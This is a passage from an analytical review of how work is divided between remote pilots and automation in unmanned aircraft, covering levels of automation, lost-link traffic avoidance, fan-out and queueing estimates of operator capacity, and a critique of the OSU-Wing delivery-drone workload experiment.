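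A single level of automation cannot describe a whole task, because an aircraft might detect traffic without any help and still leave the choice of manoeuvre entirely to the pilot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. In the traffic example, sensors might find other aircraft and software might predict their paths, both at a high level of automation. Software might then suggest a single manoeuvre, which is level 4, and the autopilot would fly whatever the pilot chose.

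Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the levels. The designer first considers how a proposed level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and readiness to question the automation. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do, adjusts the levels, and repeats the process. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation of information acquisition and analysis more readily than high automation of risky decisions, though they made an exception for cases where a person has no time to respond.

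This procedure gives designers better questions than a single scale does, but they still need data to answer them. If nobody has measured how automating a turn at level 6 affects a pilot's awareness of traffic, the designer has to guess, even when following the procedure.

### The substitution debate

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something "that was formerly carried out by a human". This wording suggests substitution, in which a machine takes over one piece of work without changing the rest.

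In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that people and machines do not have fixed strengths that a designer can simply add together. The title plays on a nickname for Fitts's list, "men are better at, machines are better at". New automation changes the work around it. People have to learn how it behaves, set it up, watch it and recover from its failures, and they develop new habits and make new kinds of mistakes. The criticism also applied to levels of automation, because they too divide a fixed amount of work. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation would work together.

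The extra work is easy to find in unmanned aircraft. The control station for NASA's Ikhana, for example, made a pilot take seven steps to answer a simple radar request. Comparing human and machine abilities at the original task would not reveal those steps.

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation* (2014). They judged it as a scientific theory, by standards such as simplicity, plausibility and how widely it applies, and thought it did well. In their view, it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, that automating a function makes sense if and only if a machine does it better than a person.

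Both sides are partly right, in part because they answer different questions. The relative abilities of people and machines explain much about which functions engineers automate over the decades, and nobody proposes that a remote pilot calculate closing speeds by hand. They explain much less about how the pilot's work will change afterwards. The two sides also disagree less than their polemics suggest, since Parasuraman and colleagues themselves wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

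The practical disagreement is over whether designers can foresee the new tasks. If they can, they can add those tasks to the analysis and compare people and machines again, with Fitts's list as a reasonable first pass. Otherwise, the comparison may give false confidence, and designers need to test a mock-up with operators before they settle the allocation. Experience suggests using a mock-up for unfamiliar automation, but the comparison may be enough for a routine autopilot function that has been in use for years.

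### Designing for interdependence

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, made a similar criticism in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them "counter-productive". The studies directed attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. They also implied, wrongly in the task force's view, that machine intelligence comes in discrete levels and that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. In its briefing slides, the board recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy.

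The task force proposed a framework with three views. The first covers who does the thinking at each echelon, from the person running a single vehicle to the commander of a larger force. The second follows the mission over time, since an allocation that suits a long transit may not suit a landing. The third sets out the trade-offs designers make in choosing an allocation.

The criticism is strongest against a label such as "a level 6 aircraft", which could hide the fact that the aircraft is landed manually but responds to a lost link automatically. It is weaker against Parasuraman and colleagues, who rate each stage of each task separately. A designer can still use their scale for one decision in one phase of flight, where the difference between consent and veto is worth keeping. Researchers have largely kept the levels, and 112 of the 123 sources in Dickerson and colleagues' review discussed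 them.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing a job into parts and assigning each part to someone overlooks the work the parties have to do together. They call this interdependence and distinguish two kinds. A hard dependency exists when one party cannot do the task without help, as when a robot can lift only 50 pounds and the load weighs more. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do the job better, as when one person warns another that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependencies well often distinguishes a great team from a good one.

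Relying on help creates new needs. In one example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a remote pilot who relies on software to suggest turns needs a way to tell it about a storm that its sensors have missed.

Johnson and colleagues group the needs of joint work under three headings. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. Directability means that each party can influence what the other does. The goal is to provide just enough of each to support the joint work, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

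They tried the approach in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest with three tasks and 26 teams from eight countries. They consider the contest an excellent evaluation of different design approaches. The contest is a demanding test of a complete system, but the teams also differed in software, staff and experience, so a team's score cannot show how much its design method contributed.

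### From allocation to storyboard: ASSURE A7

ASSURE is an alliance of universities that researches unmanned aircraft for the FAA. Its A7 project, on control station design, put function allocation into a form that pilots could examine and criticise. The work had four steps, which traffic avoidance can illustrate.

The researchers began by allocating functions. They listed what has to happen for a flight to be safe and recommended what the pilot should do and what automation could do. For avoiding traffic, the list would include detecting another aircraft, predicting its path, choosing a manoeuvre, telling the controller and returning to the route. Listing these tasks separately prevents a designer from marking "avoid traffic" as automated and forgetting that somebody still has to call the controller.

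They then derived information requirements from the allocation. If the pilot chooses the manoeuvre, the station has to show the other aircraft's position, height and direction, the time remaining, and any terrain or weather that rules out a turn. If the software chooses and the pilot can veto, the pilot also needs to see the proposed manoeuvre, the reason for it and the time left to cancel.

The next step was to draw storyboards, sequences of pictures showing what the pilot would see and do as a situation develops. One frame might show an aircraft approaching from the left, the next an alert with a suggested turn, and the next the screen after the pilot accepts. Drawing the sequence exposes gaps that designers can miss in a table, such as what the screen shows if the other aircraft also turns after the pilot accepts.

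Finally, pilots walked through the storyboards with the researchers. In such a session, a pilot says at each frame what the display means, what information is missing and what to do next. If a pilot has to ask whether the suggested turn already accounts for the controller's last instruction, the design is missing a requirement, and the team can return to the earlier steps and add it before building the control station.

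Walkthroughs require few resources and catch misunderstandings early. But a pilot studying a still picture has no other work and no time pressure, so a walkthrough can show that the pilot understands an alert, but not that the pilot would notice it after four quiet hours.

### Integrated cognitive analysis

Integrated cognitive analysis combines several methods for studying the thinking a job requires, so that the team does not end up with separate documents on steps, knowledge and displays. One way to carry out the analysis is to use Johnson and colleagues' interdependence table, which they explain part by part.

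The analyst starts with an ordinary task analysis and lists the capacities (knowledge, skills, abilities and resources) that each subtask requires. This step draws on cognitive task analysis, which records the reasoning behind a task, and on a variant, goal-directed task analysis, which records what a person needs to be aware of.

The analyst then lists the possible teams. In one, the software performs the subtask with the pilot's support, and in another they swap roles. A colour shows how well the performer could do the subtask alone. Green means it can, yellow means it can but is not completely reliable, orange means it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red means it has none.

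The colours have different meanings for a supporter. Red means it cannot help, orange means its help is essential, yellow means its help would make the result more reliable, and green means its help would make the work more efficient. The analyst looks for weaknesses that a teammate can cover, and for overlaps where two parties could help each other. From these, the team works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.

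Suppose the aircraft's software reliably detects traffic that broadcasts its position but sometimes misses gliders that do not. The software gets green for broadcasting traffic and yellow for gliders. A pilot with a good camera could spot some of the missed gliders, so the pilot gets yellow as a supporter. The designers should therefore give the pilot a way to mark a glider on the display so that the software takes it into account.

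If the link fails, the pilot's supporting cells all turn red. If the software was green for a subtask, the aircraft can continue without help. If it was yellow, the aircraft can continue, but at greater risk. If it was orange and the pilot was its only support, nobody can do the subtask, and the design has a gap. Filling in the table twice, with and without the link, is an easy way to check an allocation that looks sensible in normal flight.

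The colours are judgements, though, so two analysts could disagree about whether a detector that misses one glider in fifty should be rated yellow. The table also does not show whether that miss rate is safe enough.

### Traffic with the link up and with the link lost

The next table applies to an aircraft flying in airspace where controllers keep traffic apart. The aircraft has sensors that detect other aircraft and software that can choose a manoeuvre to avoid them.

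| | Link up | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the conflict | Onboard sensors, which feed the pilot's display, and the controller, who uses radar | Onboard sensors; the controller may also see the conflict but cannot direct the aircraft |
| Who decides | The remote pilot, normally following the controller's instructions | Onboard software, under rules that people set beforehand; the controller decides how to move other traffic |
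| Who acts | The autopilot, on the pilot's command | The autopilot, on the software's command; other pilots may also turn away |
| Who is responsible | The pilot in command for the aircraft, and the controller for the separation service | The same people, along with those who designed and approved the software and the stored procedure |

When the communication link is working, a designer can choose a level of automation by weighing the strengths of the pilot and the software. The pilot may better understand the weather and the controller's plans, while the software is faster and does not get bored.

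Fitts's comparison of people and machines assumes that both are available to do the task. When an unmanned aircraft loses its control link, the pilot's decisions cannot reach it. The aircraft therefore needs enough automation to stay stable and follow a stored procedure, even if the pilot would have judged traffic better.

If controllers keep an area clear and a person chooses a lost-link route through it before take-off, an unmanned aircraft that loses its link does not necessarily need software that avoids traffic. People have arranged the separation in advance, and the autopilot only has to follow the route. Dickerson and colleagues describe something comparable in a nuclear plant, where the natural circulation of water can cool the reactor core while operators deal with a ruptured tube. Designers can assign a safety function to a physical process or to empty airspace, as well as to a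 person or a computer. But if a glider without a transponder may enter the area, the airspace can no longer be relied on to be empty, and the case for onboard avoidance becomes much stronger.

There can be little time to avoid a collision. If two aircraft approach each other head-on at a combined 300 knots, and the sensors detect the other aircraft at four nautical miles, they will meet in 48 seconds (4 ÷ 300 of an hour). If the avoiding turn takes 20 seconds to open a safe gap, 28 seconds remain to recognise the conflict, choose a manoeuvre and start it. A one-second satellite delay uses up little of that time.

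With a 30-second lost-link timer, the chance to turn away from traffic has passed before the stored procedure begins. Designers therefore can't leave traffic avoidance to the lost-link procedure. The avoidance software has to be able to act during the wait, when neither the pilot nor the aircraft may be able to determine whether the link has failed or been interrupted briefly.

The choice between levels 5 and 6 also matters when the link is broken. A level 5 system waits for approval that cannot arrive, while a level 6 system turns without approval once the veto period ends. If its designers allowed 30 seconds for the veto, it would still turn too late. A team that wants the pilot's consent in normal flight has to specify a different rule for a broken link.

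People remain responsible for decisions they delegate to software. US flight rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft, but a pilot who has lost the link can do little except phone the controller and try to restore the link. It makes more sense to judge that pilot by earlier decisions, such as whether to update the stored route and whether to enter busy airspace. The people who wrote and approved the avoidance rules also made some of the important decisions, perhaps years before the flight.

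### Static, adaptable and adaptive allocation

Static allocation of tasks stays the same throughout an operation. In adaptable allocation, a person can change the division of tasks, for instance when a busy pilot switches traffic avoidance from requiring consent to automatic. In adaptive allocation, the system makes the change. Writers often use "dynamic" for any allocation that can change during operation.

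An adaptive system needs a trigger for shifting tasks between person and machine. In one experiment that Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling manually, but only when three had built up if an autopilot was in control. Other designs use errors, response times or bodily signals such as heart rate. Dickerson and colleagues cite an assembly job in which a robot received more of the work when its human partner slowed down or made too many mistakes, and gave it back when the person's performance recovered.

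A lost link can also trigger a change in allocation. If the aircraft starts choosing its own manoeuvres when the signal disappears, the allocation changes without a human decision, so even a largely static design can have one adaptive element. Designers need to plan for the link's return just as carefully. If control goes straight back to the pilot, the pilot may take over in the middle of an unexpected turn. With an adaptable handback, the software would keep control until the pilot has seen what the aircraft is doing and asks to take over, although a pilot who is slow to ask might let a poor manoeuvre continue.

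Adaptive allocation could help when an operator is too busy to ask for help, but it could also surprise the operator at that moment. Bainbridge stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will face the same confusion as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Adaptable allocation avoids most such surprises but adds a decision to the operator's work.

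Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 sources and kept 123, of which 111 discussed how to keep people involved. All 111 favoured dynamic over static allocation, and most favoured having a person control changes in the allocation. They found overwhelming support for moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6, and repeated warnings against automating everything that can be automated. Few sources cited Fitts's list directly, but its influence showed in the common advice to give routine work to machines and decisions to people.

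The agreement is impressive but less conclusive than it looks from the count. Many of the frameworks are based on the same two sources, Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the four-stage model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The reviewers dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, although they recovered 44 sources by checking reference lists. They also excluded research on driving, which they considered too different from running a reactor, so the review is less informative about ground vehicles. Counting the papers that recommend moderate automation also does not measure how much better it performs.

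Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved also recommended that only a human decide in high-risk situations. An unmanned aircraft that loses its control link with a glider ahead is in such a situation, but no human is available to decide. The advice can apply here only if it covers decisions people make in advance, when they set the software's rules and decide where the aircraft may fly.

### What theory cannot settle without data

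About 39 per cent of the sources in the review used purely qualitative methods, 24 per cent used quantitative ones, and most of the others mixed the two. Quantitative methods had not become significantly more common over the years. Designers can use qualitative methods to identify the functions and find gaps in an allocation, but they eventually have to choose between workable arrangements, and quantitative methods matter for that choice.

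While the link is up, the software can either wait for the pilot's approval or turn the aircraft automatically. Suppose it raises 1,000 traffic alerts, of which 50 are genuine, and the pilot rejects every false one but responds too late to one genuine alert in ten. Waiting for approval then leaves 5 conflicts unresolved. Turning automatically resolves all 50 but adds 950 unnecessary turns. If each unnecessary turn has more than a 5 in 950 chance of creating a new conflict, or about 1 in 190, turning automatically leads to more conflicts than waiting for approval. In quiet airspace the chance may be much lower, which would make turning automatically the better choice.

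These figures are invented, and the answer depends on all of them. Better sensors would reduce the false alerts, and a tired pilot might miss more of the genuine ones. Designers can't get these rates from a list of human strengths or a scale of automation, and timing a pilot in a simulator gives much better evidence than asking for that pilot's opinion at a walkthrough.

The separate abilities of people and automation do not always predict how well they perform together. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a laboratory study of a dynamic control task, performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either generated them alone.

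## Models that predict workload and crew size

Once a programme has provisionally divided the work between people and automation, it can estimate its operators' workload before building a control station. The simplest estimates need only two or three average times, while the most detailed simulate every task in a shift. All depend on figures that someone must measure on an existing system or guess. In 2024, researchers compared one such prediction with measurements of working delivery-drone pilots and found a large gap.

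### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many similar vehicles one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it for ground robots in 2003, using two averages. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as:

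fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. During those 120 seconds, the operator can attend to four others for 30 seconds each before the first needs help again, so fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

Better automation raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, so one operator could handle two robots with planning but only one without. A better control station raises fan-out by shortening interaction time. So does sending one command to several robots at once, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes about military swarms.

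Adding vehicles does not always get more done, even below the theoretical limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early studies by Olsen and Wood, in which the benefit of adding simulated robots to a search levelled off at about eight robots. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

Researchers still use fan-out to plan experiments. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, preliminary trials indicated that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control, for example after a collision warning, occupied the operator for about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every intervention took that long, one person could supervise about 263 ÷ 38 = 7 drones. This version of the formula has no "+ 1" because it divides the whole interval between interventions by the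 interaction time. In the earlier example, 150 ÷ 30 also gives five. The researchers averaged in two other kinds of intervention and chose to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. This is a sensible use of a rough estimate because the experiment can correct it.

### Adding the waiting time

A fan-out of five assumes that the vehicles need help one at a time and that the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that vehicles in practice have to wait. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do about it, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, or while the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They counted the time spent working out a solution as part of interaction time and added the other two kinds of waiting to the formula:

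fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits an average of 30 seconds before it gets its 30 seconds of attention, fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

To find out how long vehicles wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Most had military or flying experience, but none had operated real unmanned aircraft. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked from a table of text and three from a visual timeline. Another three had the timeline and computer advice on avoiding busy periods. For the last three, the automation armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

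Failure to notice a problem accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36 per cent for operators with the most automation, and by up to 67 per cent for those using other displays. Operators who received computer advice struggled badly because they became absorbed in smoothing out predicted busy periods and lost track of the aircraft.

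These percentages are rough because only three people used each display. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the capacities come from the formula, not from tests with larger and smaller fleets. The waits would probably change with fleet size.

The revised formula also treats all waiting as a loss of the operator's time. This is reasonable when the operator is idle and has not noticed a problem. But when a vehicle waits in a queue, the operator is working on another vehicle, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The formula may therefore underestimate capacity where queues cause most of the waiting. Cummings and Mitchell offered it as a more conservative upper limit and said it would not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

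### Queues and the 70 per cent threshold

Queueing theory is a way to calculate how long vehicles wait for the operator. A vehicle that needs attention joins the queue, and the operator deals with one at a time. The table is based on the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds, but the individual times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution used in textbook queueing models.

| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before attention |
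|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds |

An operator with five vehicles would always be busy, and no vehicle would wait, if the timing were regular. With random timing, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet each vehicle waits an average of 37 seconds because requests sometimes arrive close together. That wait could be far too long for an aircraft approaching another. The table also leaves out the time the operator takes to notice a request, which was the largest source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

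Utilisation is the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell state that performance suffers significantly when it exceeds 70 per cent, which would limit this operator to four vehicles. They cite a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload by Schmidt, a 1983 book by Rouse on models of human-machine interaction, and a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain on supervising autonomous vehicles. The threshold therefore has some support from unmanned systems, but it is also based partly on air traffic control. It is best used as a warning sign, because an operator who is busy 75 per cent of the time on a predictable schedule might cope better than one who is busy 60 per cent of the time with sudden rushes.

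Waits can be long even when an operator's utilisation, the share of time spent busy, is low. Using measurements of a single robot, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one person helping ten robots that were learning to handle objects would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the object. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots might call for help at once or how long they might wait. It proposes pausing any robot that is waiting, but an aircraft usually cannot pause.

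Some models put tasks in the queue instead of vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an approach that follows each task through the system and between team members. The approach can show where work piles up, but it still needs a description of the tasks.

### Building a job from its tasks

IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, is software from the US Army Research Laboratory for building task-network models, which represent a job as a set of linked tasks. For each task, the analyst enters how long it takes, how much that time varies, which tasks must come before it, and who does it. The analyst also scores each task's demands on seven components of workload: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech, fine motor, gross motor and tactile.

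The software then simulates the mission many times with randomly varying task times. At each moment it adds up the demands of everything a person is doing. In an invented example, watching a traffic map scores 5 for visual demand and 4 for cognitive demand, while answering a radio call scores 4 for auditory, 2 for speech and 5 for cognitive demand. The map has a workload of 9 and the call 11, so a pilot who does both at once has a workload of 20. The analyst can also include heat, noise, lost sleep and other stressors that make tasks slower or less accurate.

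To estimate crew size, the analyst proposes a crew, runs the simulation and looks for periods of overload and for tasks that finish late or fail. If there are too many of these, the analyst can postpone less urgent tasks, automate some or give them to another person, and run the simulation again. The number of seats is the size of the smallest crew that completes the mission within the limits. The analyst then calculates how many posts are needed to fill those seats, given shift patterns and leave.

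Simulations can also examine proposed crew cuts. Walters and French (2005), in *Estimating the Effects of Crew Number and Crew Fatigue*, ran more than 400 simulated missions with a tactical unmanned aircraft. With fewer operators than recommended and greater fatigue, mishaps rose by 33 per cent and target detections fell by 11 per cent. These figures combine the effects of both changes, so they do not show how a smaller but well-rested crew would perform. They are also predictions rather than measurements from real missions.

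IMPRINT's standard method adds the same workload for every extra vehicle, which is a weakness when one person supervises a large fleet. A pilot with 100 drones would have ten times the monitoring workload of a pilot with ten. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes this as unrealistic for a supervisor of highly automated delivery drones, who mainly scans a display. The research team looked for experiments that could supply a better relationship between fleet size and workload, but those with more than about 10 to 15 aircraft lacked the necessary data. Many were also too short or relied on participants' opinions of their own workload.

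Drawing on research on visual search, the ASSURE team assumed that workload rises in proportion to the time needed to scan the display. They also assumed that this time grows with the logarithm of the number of aircraft, so each extra aircraft adds less workload than the one before. They applied these assumptions to a supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones on routine flights and simulated 355 combinations of conditions 25 times each (8,875 runs). Changes to the shift pattern had no significant effect on workload. Fleet size and the number of drones launched together often had the largest effects, but most effects in the study were small or negligible.

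The number of runs makes these results seem more informative than they are. Assuming a logarithmic curve limits how much workload can increase, because such a curve rises slowly once a fleet is large. More runs reduce the random variation in the answer but cannot show whether the curve is right. Testing the curve would have required measurements of people supervising large fleets.

### The Oregon State University and Wing experiment

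Pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company, already did this kind of work. Julie Adams of Oregon State University, one of the ASSURE researchers, led an experiment with them in Wing's delivery simulator. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) compares an IMPRINT model's predictions with measurements from the pilots.

Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men who had supervised unmanned aircraft for an average of about three years. Each completed two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first trial, three pilots supervised drones from 10 nests (the sites where the drones are based), with an average of about 27 drones in flight. The other three supervised drones from 24 nests, with an average of about 31 in flight. In the second trial, all six supervised drones from 24 nests,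 with an average of about 76 in flight.

The drones flew their deliveries without help. The pilots watched a map of the drones, a display of crewed aircraft in the area and a text weather report. If a crewed aircraft came too close or the weather became unsafe, the pilots were supposed to pause the system, which stopped new departures but let drones already in the air finish their trips. The pilots could not order individual drones to land, because the researchers had excluded that command.

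Each trial had six ten-minute blocks, always in the same order. Three routine blocks alternated with an encounter with one crewed aircraft, an encounter with two, and a change to bad weather. The researchers designed the encounters to need attention but not a pause, while the weather change required a pause.

For its predictions, the team used this formula for the workload of monitoring a fleet:

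w = a(1 + r ln n)

In this equation, w is the workload, a is the workload of monitoring a single aircraft, n is the number of aircraft and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate r determines how quickly workload rises with fleet size. Adams and colleagues set r to 0.5, based on the ASSURE project and a trial described in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

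The two smaller fleets averaged 29 aircraft, which gives w = a(1 + 0.5 × 3.37), or about 2.68a. For 76 aircraft, w = a(1 + 0.5 × 4.33), or about 3.17a. The formula predicts about 18 per cent more workload for a fleet 2.6 times as large. IMPRINT's standard method would have multiplied the monitoring workload by 2.6.

The full model also included the encounters, the weather and the questions researchers asked during the trials. It predicted a mean workload of 77.8 with the smaller fleets and 91.8 with the larger one, also a rise of 18 per cent. Both means were well above 60, the level at which the researchers considered a pilot overloaded. In the routine blocks alone, the predicted rise ranged from 18 to 25 per cent.

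Pilots wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate and breathing, an eye tracker, a microphone, and bands that detected muscle activity in their forearms. An algorithm converted these signals and the noise level in the room into a workload score from 0 to 100. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions that tested their situation awareness.

| Average result | 10 nests, about 27 drones | 24 nests, about 31 drones | 24 nests, about 76 drones |
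|---|---|---|---|
| Workload predicted by the model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots, as a percentage of the maximum | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers on situation awareness | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Interactions with displays and reference materials per pilot | 181 | 344 | 206 |

### Why the prediction missed

Adams and colleagues attributed the gap to limitations of the modelling tool and a lack of accurate workload models for this kind of work. IMPRINT dates from a time when operators had more to do for each vehicle, and some of its assumptions fit Wing's drones poorly. For example, the model treated two crewed aircraft as separate problems and added their demands. It predicted that the double encounter would be the hardest part of both trials, with a mean workload of 118.7 for the larger fleet. The sensors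 measured 27.2, the lowest score of any block in that trial. A pilot watching a traffic display can often track two nearby aircraft at once, and Wing's pilots had few decisions to make about either.

But the two scales may not be comparable. The sensor score cannot exceed 100, while the model predicted a score above 100 for the double encounter. The model adds up the demands that analysts assign to tasks, whereas the sensor score is calculated from bodily signals. Both scales use 60 as the overload line, but the experiment didn't establish that 60 represents the same workload on each. The difference between 92 and 29 therefore doesn't show that the model overestimated workload by a factor of three.

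The model's predictions for the routine blocks averaged about 67 with the smaller fleets. Dividing by the formula's multiplier of 2.68 gives a workload of about 25 for a single drone, or slightly less if some of the 67 came from answering the researchers' questions. The sensors gave scores of between 25 and 34 in the routine blocks, roughly what the model would have predicted for one drone or a very small fleet. This could mean that watching 76 autonomous drones is hardly more work than watching one, in which case r should be close to zero. It could also mean that the sensor scale gives lower numbers. Measuring the same pilots with one drone, then five, then ten would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment had no fleets that small.

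The predictions also came from very few simulations, three for each of the smaller fleets and six for the larger one. The larger fleet averaged about 90 drones in the first week and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not discover why. The model predicted slightly more workload for the week with fewer drones, which contradicts its formula and is probably due to chance.

### Does fleet size matter?

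The similar sensor scores are good evidence that going from about 30 to 76 of these drones did not overload these pilots in these conditions. The problems with the prediction do not undermine this comparison of the larger and smaller fleets, because it doesn't require the model and the sensors to share a scale. Adams and colleagues also wrote that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that increasing the number of aircraft harms a pilot's performance, but this broader claim has several weaknesses.

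The experiment had only six pilots, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that it had an 89 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized one. They did find a very small but statistically reliable increase in workload with the larger fleet, mostly late in the double encounter.

Every pilot also supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice. Workload was highest at the start of the first trial, when many pilots said they did not know what to expect, and fell as they settled in. Practice could therefore have hidden an effect of fleet size. In the first routine block, the sensor score was about 7 per cent lower with the larger fleet. By the third, it was about 11 per cent higher, at 27.7 compared with an average of 24.9. These differences are within the normal variation between scores, so they don't establish that fleet size mattered, but they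 suggest that half the pilots should have started with the larger fleet.

Wing had an interest in the result, because a company that can assign more drones to each pilot needs fewer pilots. It supplied the pilots, simulator, interface and training facility, and its staff triggered the encounters. The researchers had also predicted that fleet size would make no difference. This doesn't show that anyone biased the results, and studying experienced delivery-drone pilots without a company's help would have been difficult. But employees may be reluctant to tell researchers that their job is too demanding, which makes the low self-ratings less persuasive than the sensor data. An independent team should repeat the experiment with another company's pilots.

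The most worrying result was how slowly the pilots responded to bad weather. The weather report changed a little over two minutes into the final block. In the first trial, four of the six pilots had not paused the system when the researchers questioned them about two minutes later, and three still had not paused it after more than five minutes. Most of the wrong answers about situation awareness came from this block. The overall scores of over 90 per cent are misleading because the correct answer to many of the other questions was that nothing was about to change.

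These delays occurred with the smaller fleets, and the pilots did better with 76 drones, probably because they had learned to check the weather report. The delays are not evidence, then, that larger fleets are harder to supervise. The text report also replaced Wing's usual weather tools, which might have attracted attention sooner. Still, the delays show that a pilot with a normal workload score can fail to notice something important. Cummings and Mitchell had found that the same kind of delay was the largest source of waiting in their experiment, and a model that only adds up task demands can leave it out.

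The experiment is consistent with fan-out, which depends on how much attention each vehicle needs and how long it can operate without any. Suppose each delivery drone needs three minutes of individual attention once every ten hours of flight. Fan-out is then 36,000 ÷ 180 + 1 = 201, so a pilot with 76 drones would be well below the limit. The pilot's work would still increase with the fleet, from about nine minutes of attention an hour for 30 drones to about 23 minutes for 76.

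In Wing's simulator, the pilots had almost no such work. One pause applied to the whole fleet, and the drones dealt with their own problems. Encounters and weather changes were also no more frequent with 76 drones than with 30. The experiment is strong evidence against IMPRINT's assumption that every additional vehicle adds a fixed amount of work, at least for drones this autonomous. It is much weaker evidence about fleets in which individual drones sometimes fail and need a pilot to intervene.

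### Later models and the missing second phase

The team planned a second phase to examine factors it expected to affect pilots more, such as the size of the area, its geographical diversity and its drone density. It does not appear to have published results from that phase. In July 2025 Adams was still presenting the first phase, according to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025). Adams told the group, which brings together government, industry and academic researchers, that communication requirements affect workload and performance more than the number of aircraft does. The experiment could not test that explanation because Wing's pilots did not have to communicate with staff at the nests.

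*Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper from the same team, modelled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. According to its abstract, the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, and other visual and cognitive demands seemed to explain the changes. This fits the earlier findings but does not independently confirm them.

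Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes the team's wildfire simulation, in which certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting aircraft while following radio instructions and avoiding other traffic. They managed the four aircraft successfully but performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two approached at once from distant places. A pilot could therefore struggle with four aircraft in one job and comfortably supervise 76 in another, so a crew-size model needs to represent the radio calls and avoidance decisions as well as the number of vehicles.

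Researchers have not settled how to measure the results of multi-aircraft operations. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a subgroup of the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, formerly the m:N Working Group, was still developing an evaluation framework with metrics for workload, system performance and safety.

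## Laboratory experiments with operators and automation

Experiments can test the assumptions in workload models about how people respond to automation. Researchers give participants the same simulated vehicles and change one thing, such as how much the software does or how often it makes mistakes. If they assign participants to conditions at random and the results differ, the change is probably the cause. Field trials and accident reports rarely allow such a clean comparison. However, the researchers have to simplify the job, and the participants are usually students who do it for an hour or two.

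### One, two and four aircraft

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, reports an early multi-aircraft experiment. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two and four simulated aircraft. They used manual control, automation that waited for their consent, and automation that acted unless they objected. One group had a decision aid that was always right and the other had one that was right 95 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not tell either group which it had.

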